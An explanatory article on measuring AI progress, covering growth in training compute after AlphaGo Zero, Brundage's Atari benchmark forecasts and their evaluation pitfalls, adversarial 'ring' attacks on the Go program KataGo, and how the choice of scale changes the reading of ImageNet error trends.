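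So the strongest versions used the least hardware during play. AlphaGo Zero also addressed Brundage's adjustment for data, because it learned from the rules, without human games. He had written that people might not know how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of games until DeepMind tried this.

Much of the computing had moved into training, though, and Brundage's adjustment covered only the machines used in play. AlphaGo Zero took about twice as much training compute as Master, which had used far more than any earlier system. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the version that needed 176 GPUs to beat Fan. DeepMind had in effect done the calculation in advance, during training, instead of at every move. A hardware adjustment to AlphaGo Zero's result therefore has to include training compute.

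### The growth of training compute

Seven months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the compute used in the largest training runs, starting in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, and with AlphaGo Zero at the top. It reported that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

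OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates how much compute was used to train each system. OpenAI preferred to count the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiply by the number of examples the system processed. If a research paper gave too little detail for this, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that GPUs achieved a third of their top speed. The results are in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. For AlexNet, the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which matters little on a curve that rises 300,000-fold.

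OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend might well last several more years, and saw this as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the growth in training compute could remain affordable. It used a doubling time of 3.5 months, OpenAI's original figure according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). Computing was becoming ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million. At that rate of growth, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Google or Amazon, within 3.5 to 4.5 years.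 After five or six years, it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of the US economy, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so the trend had at most 3.5 to 10 years left.

Carey also noted that, if the trend continued, the largest experiment would reach 7 million petaflop/s-days within 3.5 years. That is a middle estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Carey treated it as a very rough guide to the compute a machine might need to match an adult, if its learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's.

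In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel thought the data supported pessimism at least as well as optimism. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth would also run out sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, people treat fast-rising inputs as a worrying sign for future research. Garfinkel accepted that AI might be different, for example if abilities emerge once compute passes a threshold set by the human brain, but he found it hard to make that argument convincing. He expected progress to slow down fairly soon unless something major changed.

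The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months ended before it became too expensive to continue. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that the largest model of 2020, the language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, it would have used about 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems, while OpenAI's original trend used 15. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They also separated a group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every 10 months. They first picked this group by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

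AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero make it hard to fit a trend line to training compute, because they used far more than other systems of their time. They made OpenAI's trend steeper because they came at the end of it, but later trends include them near the start, which makes those trends flatter. Among systems that set a record for compute after 2016, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 7.5 months without these two. Including them makes it longer, though the paper gives two different figures, 8.5 months in its table and a year in its text.

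More recent growth in training compute has been fast but steadier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), or doubled every 5.2 months. It lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3,100 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, compute doubled about every eight months.

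Carey was therefore right that the steep trend could not last, and the largest run came close to the brain-simulation figure, though about seven years after Carey wrote instead of three and a half. Garfinkel's expectation was less accurate, because AI systems kept improving very quickly even though growth in the largest runs slowed after 2017.

### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimated that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go a year later with an eighth of the compute.

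Language models are harder to compare, because benchmarks saturate too quickly to give a long record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which models of different sizes share the same training recipe. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the three families gave quite different values of k, and the full range of estimates runs from no improvement to 50-fold a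 year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the cheapest model to reach each capability level. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

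Most of these estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without recent innovations. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas an earlier study had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. The main exception to the assumption was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the training run. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data together accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. The evidence is indirect because, as Ho points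 out, their experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the models they drew conclusions about.

If the value of a method depends on scale, then how much of AlphaGo's jump was hardware may depend on the size of the machine chosen for the comparison. Brundage made a similar point in 2016, arguing that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player on the computers of 10 or 20 years earlier, and that on those of 10 or 20 years later the same project might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

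### Losing to weak players

A rating is valid only within its pool, so it can miss a weakness that no player in the pool exploits. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported such a weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could beat it. No single rating can fit both results, because under the Elo formula the first puts the second program about 600 points above KataGo and the other puts it far below.

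The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on KGS without computer help during play. The strategy also worked against other leading programs.

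KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

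## Atari: a trend that was extrapolated and came true

The Atari benchmark tests whether one learning method can master dozens of games, whereas chess and Go ratings each describe play at a single game. Brundage extrapolated the benchmark's trend, and his forecasts came true, but only if we count results that relied on very large computing resources and particular test conditions.

### Many games on one scale

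In 2013, Marc Bellemare, Michael Bowling and two colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a modern computer run games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. The program that plays, called an agent, usually receives only the screen image and the score, and chooses joystick moves. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues write that the games are appealing because they vary widely, challenge people, and were not made by AI researchers, who might have favoured a particular method.

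Most agents on this benchmark use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, which trained a deep neural network to estimate how much future score each move would bring, became the first to reach human level on a large share of the games. Later papers usually covered 49 to 57 games. Researchers normally use the same algorithm and settings for every game but train a separate copy on each. A good result therefore shows that the method is general, although a copy trained on one game can't play the others.

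Raw scores have no common unit. In figures from *Observe and Look Further* (2018), the average human score is 9.6 in Boxing and 36,517 in Asteroids. Researchers therefore convert each score to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the agent 1,700, the agent scores 1,500/1,000, or 150%.

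Researchers then have to combine dozens of percentages into a single number. Suppose an agent scores 40%, 90%, 150%, 300% and 4,000% on five games. The median, or middle score, is 150%, while the mean is 916%. Doubling the top score to 8,000% would raise the mean to 1,716% without changing the median. But the median would also stay at 150% if the two lowest scores fell to zero.

Real results are just as uneven across games. *Observe and Look Further* reports that DeepMind's agent Rainbow scored 814,684 points in Atlantis, where the human average was 26,575, but only 39 in Bowling, where the human average was 147. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports an improvement that raised the median score from 111% to 128% and the mean from 418% to 551%, but notes that one game, Video Pinball, dominated the mean. Most researchers, including Brundage, therefore considered the median more informative.

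### The lines of April 2016

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores to date and extended each with a straight line and an exponential curve. The following month he predicted a median of 190–250% by the end of the year, roughly the range between the two extrapolations. He specified the no-op condition, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, at the start of each test game. By January 2017 two new DeepMind papers had median scores near the bottom and top of his range, and he judged the forecast fairly accurate.

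The forecast matched the results less closely than it appeared to. The result near the top of Brundage's range, about 250%, came from an agent called UNREAL, whose makers had tuned its settings separately for each game. Brundage later put the best 2016 result without such tuning at about 150%, which is below his range. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) also lists the 250% under a different starting condition from the no-op test, where UNREAL scored 331%, which is above the range.

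He had made no numerical forecast for the mean, which had reached 877%, well above even his exponential curve. In January 2017 he put three Atari forecasts for the end of the year on record:

- a best median between 300% and 500% (80% confidence)
- a best median between 400% and 500% (60% confidence)
- a best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% (60% confidence)

The wider median range allowed for straight-line or exponential growth, and the narrower one assumed exponential growth. He read the numbers off the graph by eye and drew no error bars, although he said a serious version would have them.

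In October 2017, *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent and reached a median score of 223%. DeepMind then announced Ape-X, with a median of 434%. Some papers reported mean scores above 1,500%. Brundage marked all three forecasts true after consulting Bellemare.

Whether the narrower median forecast came true depends on how the test games start, which he had not specified. Ape-X scored 434% from no-op starts but 358% from human starts, where each test game begins at a point taken from an expert's play. The 358% score satisfies only the wider forecast.

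### How much of the rise was resources

Ape-X used far more computing and practice than earlier agents. Horgan and colleagues collected the figures in the table. A frame is one image of the game, and a core is one processing unit of an ordinary computer chip.

| Agent | Frames per game | Hardware per game | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 1 GPU | 79% | 68% |
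| Prioritized Dueling | 200 million | 1 GPU | 172% | 115% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 1 GPU | 223% | 153% |
| UNREAL (tuned per game) | 250 million | 16 cores | 331% | 250% |
| Ape-X | 22,800 million | 376 cores, 1 GPU | 434% | 358% |

At normal speed, 200 million frames take about 38 days to play. Ape-X used 114 times as many, or about 12 years of play per game, and gathered them in five days by running hundreds of copies of the game at once.

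Bellemare told Brundage that this made Ape-X a poor measure of progress in AI technology, because "it's more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He thought all three forecasts would have failed if results had to use the same amount of compute as earlier ones. But he saw some merit in making such methods work on large distributed systems, and he agreed that progress with equal resources had been significant.

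Brundage accepted the objection but didn't change the verdicts. He replied that the forecasts were true as written, but that a reader who didn't know about the compute might overestimate the progress. The best median he knew of with resources like those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223%. He guessed that a longer run or a few additions could have taken Rainbow past 300%, but nobody had shown this by the deadline.

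An experiment by Horgan and colleagues supports Bellemare. They trained Ape-X on six games with between 8 and 256 actors, the copies of the agent that play and collect experience. Scores rose consistently as they added actors, although the learning algorithm and the number of updates to the network stayed the same. But resources alone were not enough, since Gorila, an earlier distributed version of DQN, ran on more than 100 processors and reached a median of only 96% on 49 games. Ape-X also contained several of the improvements in Rainbow, so its score came from both better methods and more hardware, as AlphaGo's rating did.

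The single-GPU results rise from 79% to 172% to 223%, which looks closer to a straight line than to the exponential trend that Brundage extended, though three points are too few to settle the shape. His forecast came true because somebody spent much more on training, which he could not have predicted from the trend line.

Progress in learning speed was easier to credit to algorithms. Rainbow matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames, about a twenty-ninth of what DQN trained on, and took under ten hours on one GPU to do it. Brundage had also predicted, with 70% confidence, that some agent would match the 2016 agent A3C with 5% of its data. He and Bellemare agreed that Rainbow had done so, but they had trouble working out how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which would have put Rainbow just short of the target, then compared several papers and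 estimated about a billion.

### Why Atari papers are hard to compare

The starting conditions exist because the original console had no source of randomness. Every game begins in the same state, and the same moves always have the same result, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. Bellemare and colleagues built a program called the Brute to do this. It repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In a 2015 comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

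Starting each game from a random point only partly solves the problem, because everything after that point is still predictable. Machado and colleagues instead proposed sticky actions, where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action and ignoring the new one. In the game Asterix, this cut the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Across 60 games, sticky actions had little effect on DQN, so its results did not depend mainly on memorised sequences. Brundage plotted results from the older, predictable version of the benchmark.

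Machado and colleagues found other differences between papers that readers often overlooked:

- Some researchers end a training game when the agent loses one life, and others only when the whole game is over.
- Some count every frame of experience, while others do not make clear whether they include the frames that the agent skips between decisions.
- Some tune their settings on a few games and test on the rest, while others tune on all of them or on each one separately.
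- Some report the average score at the end of training, and others the best version that appeared at any point during it.

Reporting only the best version of a learning method can hide a later collapse in its performance. In the game Centipede, one method reached a high score early and then lost most of it, but a report of its best version would show only the high score. Machado and colleagues recommended averaging the scores from the last 100 games of training instead, which penalises unstable methods.

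### Random seeds and repeated runs

Training also involves chance. The network starts with random weights, and the agent tries random moves, so two runs of the same program can end with different scores. A number called the seed determines the program's random choices.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). A reader shown the two learning curves would probably have concluded that they came from different algorithms and that one was better. The experiment did not use Atari games, but Atari results also normally came from five or fewer runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that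 every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used at most five seeds. Machado and colleagues point out that the original DQN results came from a single run per game.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark that gives an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Reliable medians needed about 50 to 100 runs, but most papers used 3 to 10. Even when they compared an algorithm with itself, using 100 runs on each side, the medians could differ by 20%.

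Some published rankings were probably wrong. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, because CURL's reported score was the highest it reached in training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored both the same way, DER did better. On the full 200-million-frame benchmark, the plausible score ranges for several supposedly different agents overlapped heavily. More runs would narrow these ranges, but five runs on each of more than 50 games already take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

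Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. A single extreme score can't dominate it and, unlike the median, it changes when an agent fails on nearly half the games. It also needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it as its main measure, and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still studied run-to-run variation.

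Noise also tends to push a performance curve somewhat too high, because a record is more likely to come from a lucky run than an unlucky one. Rainbow's 223%, for example, came from a single run. This noise could reverse the order of two agents a few points apart, but it could not explain a rise from 79% to 434%.

### Game points are not odds

Constantin thought Brundage's Atari trend looked exponential but suggested it might still be linear in Elo rating. If Atari scores behaved like odds of winning, their exponential growth would be the same kind of progress as the linear growth in chess ratings.

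Converting Atari scores to Elo points is misleading because the scores don't measure how often an agent would beat an opponent. A tenfold increase in odds corresponds to 400 Elo points, so if scores are treated as odds, the rise from DQN's 79% to Ape-X's 434%, a factor of 5.5, would be worth 296 points. Ape-X would then win about 85% of its contests with DQN. But an agent that always scored 110% would win every contest with a tester who always scored 100%, which implies an unlimited Elo lead. An agent that scored 4,000% in one game out of ten and nothing in the others would average 400% but lose nine contests out of ten to the same tester.

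How much a score grows also depends on how the game awards points. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares DeepMind's Agent57 after 1 billion and 90 billion frames of training. Its score rose from 3,094 to 252,890 in Alien, about 82-fold, but only from 97.9 to 99.9 in Boxing, because a boxer wins by a knockout at 100 points. The same agent with the same extra training would therefore produce a steep curve in Alien and a nearly flat one in Boxing.

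A fair test of Constantin's suggestion would compare agents game by game and count how often one outscores the other. Agarwal and colleagues define such a measure, the average probability that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. An analyst could convert these probabilities to Elo ratings and plot them against time. But papers of the period seldom published the scores of individual runs, which this would require, so there is no good evidence that the trend was linear in Elo.

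### Montezuma's Revenge and the bottom of the list

With 57 games, the median is the 29th score in order. The 28 scores below it could all be zero without changing it. For several years the games near the bottom included Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground temple full of traps. An agent may have to make hundreds of correct moves before it earns its first points. An agent moving at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. Machado and colleagues found that DQN occasionally earned points in this game by chance but did not learn to earn them consistently.

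In January 2017 Brundage gave a 70% chance that an agent would exceed 120% of the tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of the year. No agent did so reliably. A 2016 paper co-written by Bellemare had reported one run well above that level, but other seeds and settings did not reproduce it. Brundage attributed his error partly to trusting a few optimistic experts. The median score had kept rising as he expected, but it could not be used to predict when an agent would solve this particular game.

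The gap persisted as average scores climbed. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that two of the best earlier agents, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human baseline on 51 and 52 of the 57 games. They scored above 1,000% on many games, but often learned nothing on those where they fell short. The two main causes were difficulty exploring, as in Montezuma's Revenge, and delayed reward, as in Skiing. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but receives no score until the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves caused the penalty.

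Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which keeps it exploring when the game offers no points. It also learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to later rewards. During training, a selection method tracks which ways earn the most points in each game and uses them more often. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, had used the same kind of reward for novelty and did well on some hard games. But it used all its ways of playing equally often, and in Surround it did little better than random play.

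For this purpose, the number of games above 100% is a better measure than the median. Another option is to cap every score at 100% before averaging. In the earlier five-game example, the capped scores would be 40%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which average 86%. The agent could then raise its average only by improving on the two games where it was still below the tester. Brundage's upward line accurately showed the agents' progress, even though the same agents had long failed on Montezuma's Revenge.

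### Faster learning and stronger opponents

Agent57's results after 90 billion frames required about 47 years of play per game. Researchers then tried to reduce the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* presents MEME, an agent that passed the human baseline on all 57 games with about a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 had needed. After 200 million frames, MEME scored 41,049 in Alien, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 after a billion. Learning speed thus kept improving after the number of games at human level had reached its maximum, as Brundage had expected when he suggested it as a metric that could outlast final scores.

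The human baseline was also open to dispute. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) proposed comparing agents with human world records and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong. If a record holder beats random play by ten times as much as the tester does, a score of 434% against the tester becomes 43% against the record holder. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conceded that the usual baseline might underestimate what people can do, but kept it as a standard of reasonable performance.

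Neither standard is obviously right. The tester was one professional, while a record is the best result from many players, some of whom practised for years. The usual test also stops each game after 30 minutes, which limits the agent's score in games that a skilled player can continue for much longer. A score above 100% supports the claim that an agent outplayed DeepMind's tester under those rules, but it doesn't show that the agent plays better than the best people.

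A high score on an Atari game doesn't show that the agent has learned the game as a person would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested trained agents on altered versions of Atari games. The agents' scores dropped sharply even when the change made a game easier, which suggests that the agents had relied on shortcuts that worked only in the original.

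## ImageNet: how the choice of scale changes the story

Many Atari scores have no fixed upper limit, but a system that labels photographs can't be right more than 100% of the time. As ImageNet scores neared that limit, progress looked slow to people who counted right answers but steady to people who compared error rates.

### The contest and its winners

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested them on photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. Each photograph has one official label, although it may show several things. A picture labelled "desk" often also contains a screen and a coffee mug. The organisers therefore let each system name five categories per photograph, and accepted the answer if the official label was among them. The top-5 error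 is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. The stricter top-1 error counts only the first guess. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the first five years, reports that both measures put the entries in the same order.

The table shows the winning top-5 error among systems that used only the contest's own training photographs. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' account. The later ones come from the slides *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), and, for the final year, from ImageNet's results page.

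| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.75 | 25% |

AlexNet won in 2012, and most entrants used deep neural networks from 2013 onwards. The organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so the first three results come from slightly different tests. According to ImageNet (2017), the classification data then stayed the same until the competition ended.

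### Points or halvings

Constantin plotted accuracy, the share of photographs that the winner labelled correctly. Accuracy jumped in 2012 and then levelled off, and Constantin suggested that image recognition might be nearly solved. Constantin soon added a correction to the top of the post, noting that gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, performance had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

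Going from 94% to 97% accuracy is a gain of three points, and it also halves the error, from 6% to 3%. Going from 72% to 75% is a gain of three points too, but it removes only 11% of the errors. The winners' accuracy rose by 5.4 points a year between 2010 and 2014 and by only 1.5 points a year between 2014 and 2017, which looks like a sharp slowdown. In both periods, though, the error fell by an average of 30% a year. Over all seven years it fell to about a twelfth of its starting value:

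(2.25 / 28.2)^(1/7) ≈ 0.70

The error fell faster than average from 2011 to 2015, by 39% a year, and more slowly from 2015 to 2017, by 21% a year, so progress slowed even on a logarithmic scale. Constantin's data stopped in 2016, so it included only one of the slower years.

The better scale depends on the purpose. If someone has to correct every wrong label in a library of a million photographs, either of the three-point gains above avoids 30,000 corrections, so points are the right unit. Ratios matter more when a single mistake spoils the work. If a task needs 20 correct labels in a row and mistakes are independent, a system with 94% accuracy completes it 29% of the time, and one with 97% accuracy completes it 54% of the time. At 72% or 75% accuracy, the chance is below half a per cent.

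Extrapolating from ratios is also safer. A straight line through the errors of 2010 and 2014 reaches zero about 15 months after the 2014 result and then turns negative. Continuing a 30% yearly fall from 2014 gives an error of 2.3% for 2017, almost exactly the winning result, although it overestimates the errors of 2015 and 2016.

### When the remaining errors are few or false

On a logarithmic scale, a fall in error from 0.2% to 0.1% looks as large as a fall from 20% to 10%. This is misleading when only a few test items separate the systems. Constantin's post also covered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The lowest error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, 0.23% within 15 years and 0.21% within 20.

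The last step on MNIST, from 23 mistakes to 21 on 10,000 digits, cut errors by 9%. On a logarithmic scale, that is as large as the ImageNet winners' improvement in 2011, which would mean 2,400 fewer mistakes in a test of 100,000 photographs. A system that makes 23 mistakes on one set of digits could by chance make anywhere from about 14 to 32 on another set of the same size, so the scores can't show which system was better.

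Wrong labels in the test data cause another distortion. Suppose 1% of the official labels are wrong and a system never reproduces them. If its real error falls from 4% to 2%, 1% and 0.5%, its measured error falls from about 5% to 3%, 2% and 1.5%. The measured reductions are 40%, 33% and 25%, so progress appears to slow on a logarithmic scale even though the real error halved each time.

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong differ widely. The organisers found about five in 1,500 test photographs, or 0.3%. But they were examining the mistakes of one person and one system, so they could easily have missed wrong labels that didn't count against either. Later researchers checked the 50,000 validation photographs, a separate set with public labels that most papers use for testing. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) combined five people's judgements of each proposed label and ended up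 with no acceptable label for 3,163 photographs, or 6%.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate. Seven annotators trained by the researchers relabelled the validation set with suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show things from several categories. Some mistakes are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take expertise to spot, such as a sidewinder labelled as the nearly identical Saharan horned viper. The annotators were not wildlife experts, so the 12% is uncertain.

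A top-5 error of 2.25% is possible with this many wrong labels partly because five guesses leave room for both the wrong label and the right one. Systems also learn to make the labellers' mistakes. Among photographs with a valid category, a system that was always right by the new labels could match the old ones at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, the most accurate system that Volkov and colleagues tested, matches the old labels 91.3% of the time but is wrong on 8.6% of these photographs by the new labels. Their figures imply that it gave the old label for at least 1,370 photographs where that label is wrong, about a third of the mislabelled photographs in this group. It probably learned the labellers' habits from the training labels.

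A system can learn to imitate the labellers' mistakes, so wrong labels don't set a hard lower limit on measured error. On a logarithmic scale, the resulting drop in error looks like rapid progress. The abstract of *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that the gains of then-recent systems were substantially smaller on its new labels than on the old ones.

Some of the remaining errors were real, though. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts examined the mistakes that the best systems still made. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which appears to summarise the same study, nearly half the supposed errors were acceptable alternative labels, but human reviewers could readily identify about 40% as mistakes.

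### Was AlexNet a discontinuity?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological trends, measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. It works out how much a technology had been improving each year, divides the size of the jump by that amount, and subtracts the year that passed. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does this on three scales. The third, one divided by the error rate, is the average number of photographs per mistake.

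| Scale | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Halvings of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years on any of these scales. It preferred the last two, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting one from 2% to 1%.

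The conclusion is fragile because the earlier trend is based on only two contests. A straight line fits any two points, and AI Impacts called the curve's shape before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same calculation would put AlexNet more than ten years ahead on the logarithmic scale. The organisers' changes to the categories could have caused a difference that large.

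Other evidence shows more clearly that AlexNet was far better than its rivals. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, and AlexNet's lead over it was much too wide to be chance. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the AlexNet paper, also reports an error of 17.0% for AlexNet on the 2010 test data, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. This comparison avoids the problem of changing categories.

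The later results suggest that 2012 brought a faster rate of progress as well as a jump. AlexNet cut the previous winner's error by 36%, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 made larger cuts of 43% and 46%. A one-off jump would have left the yearly improvement near its old rate of 9%. Constantin was right that deep learning broke the trend in image recognition, but the record before 2012 is too short to estimate how many years ahead of the trend it was. Constantin also noted that the jump might reflect greater processing power. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, and the contest results do not separate the effect of its design from that of its hardware.

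### The 5% human line

Charts of these results often show human error as a line at about 5%, which is one person's score. In the experiment described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, that person practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing five categories for each from a list with example pictures. This took about a minute per photograph, and the error was 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same photographs. Another person, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the correct category in the list.

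People without training do worse. Five who tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median error of 19%. The contest winners therefore passed the typical untrained person in 2012, the less practised annotator in 2013 and the better one in 2015.

The last of these crossings attracted the most attention. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) described this as the first published result to surpass humans on the test, but cautioned that it did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. The human figure is based on about 77 mistakes by one person, which gives it a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way. A lead of 0.16 points was therefore not evidence that the machine was better than even this one person.

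The human baseline also depends on the choice of categories, which include 118 breeds of dog. The organisers attributed 37% of the better annotator's mistakes to fine distinctions, such as between breeds or species, and another 24% to not knowing that the correct category existed. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's mistakes.

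Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared people and machines more carefully. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, with the help of a 400-page guide and a dog-show judge, then labelled 1,000 ImageNet photographs. People and machines each gave a single answer, which counted as correct if it correctly named anything in the picture. This removed a weakness of top-5 scoring, which lets a system that can't tell ImageNet's five kinds of turtle apart name all five and be marked correct.

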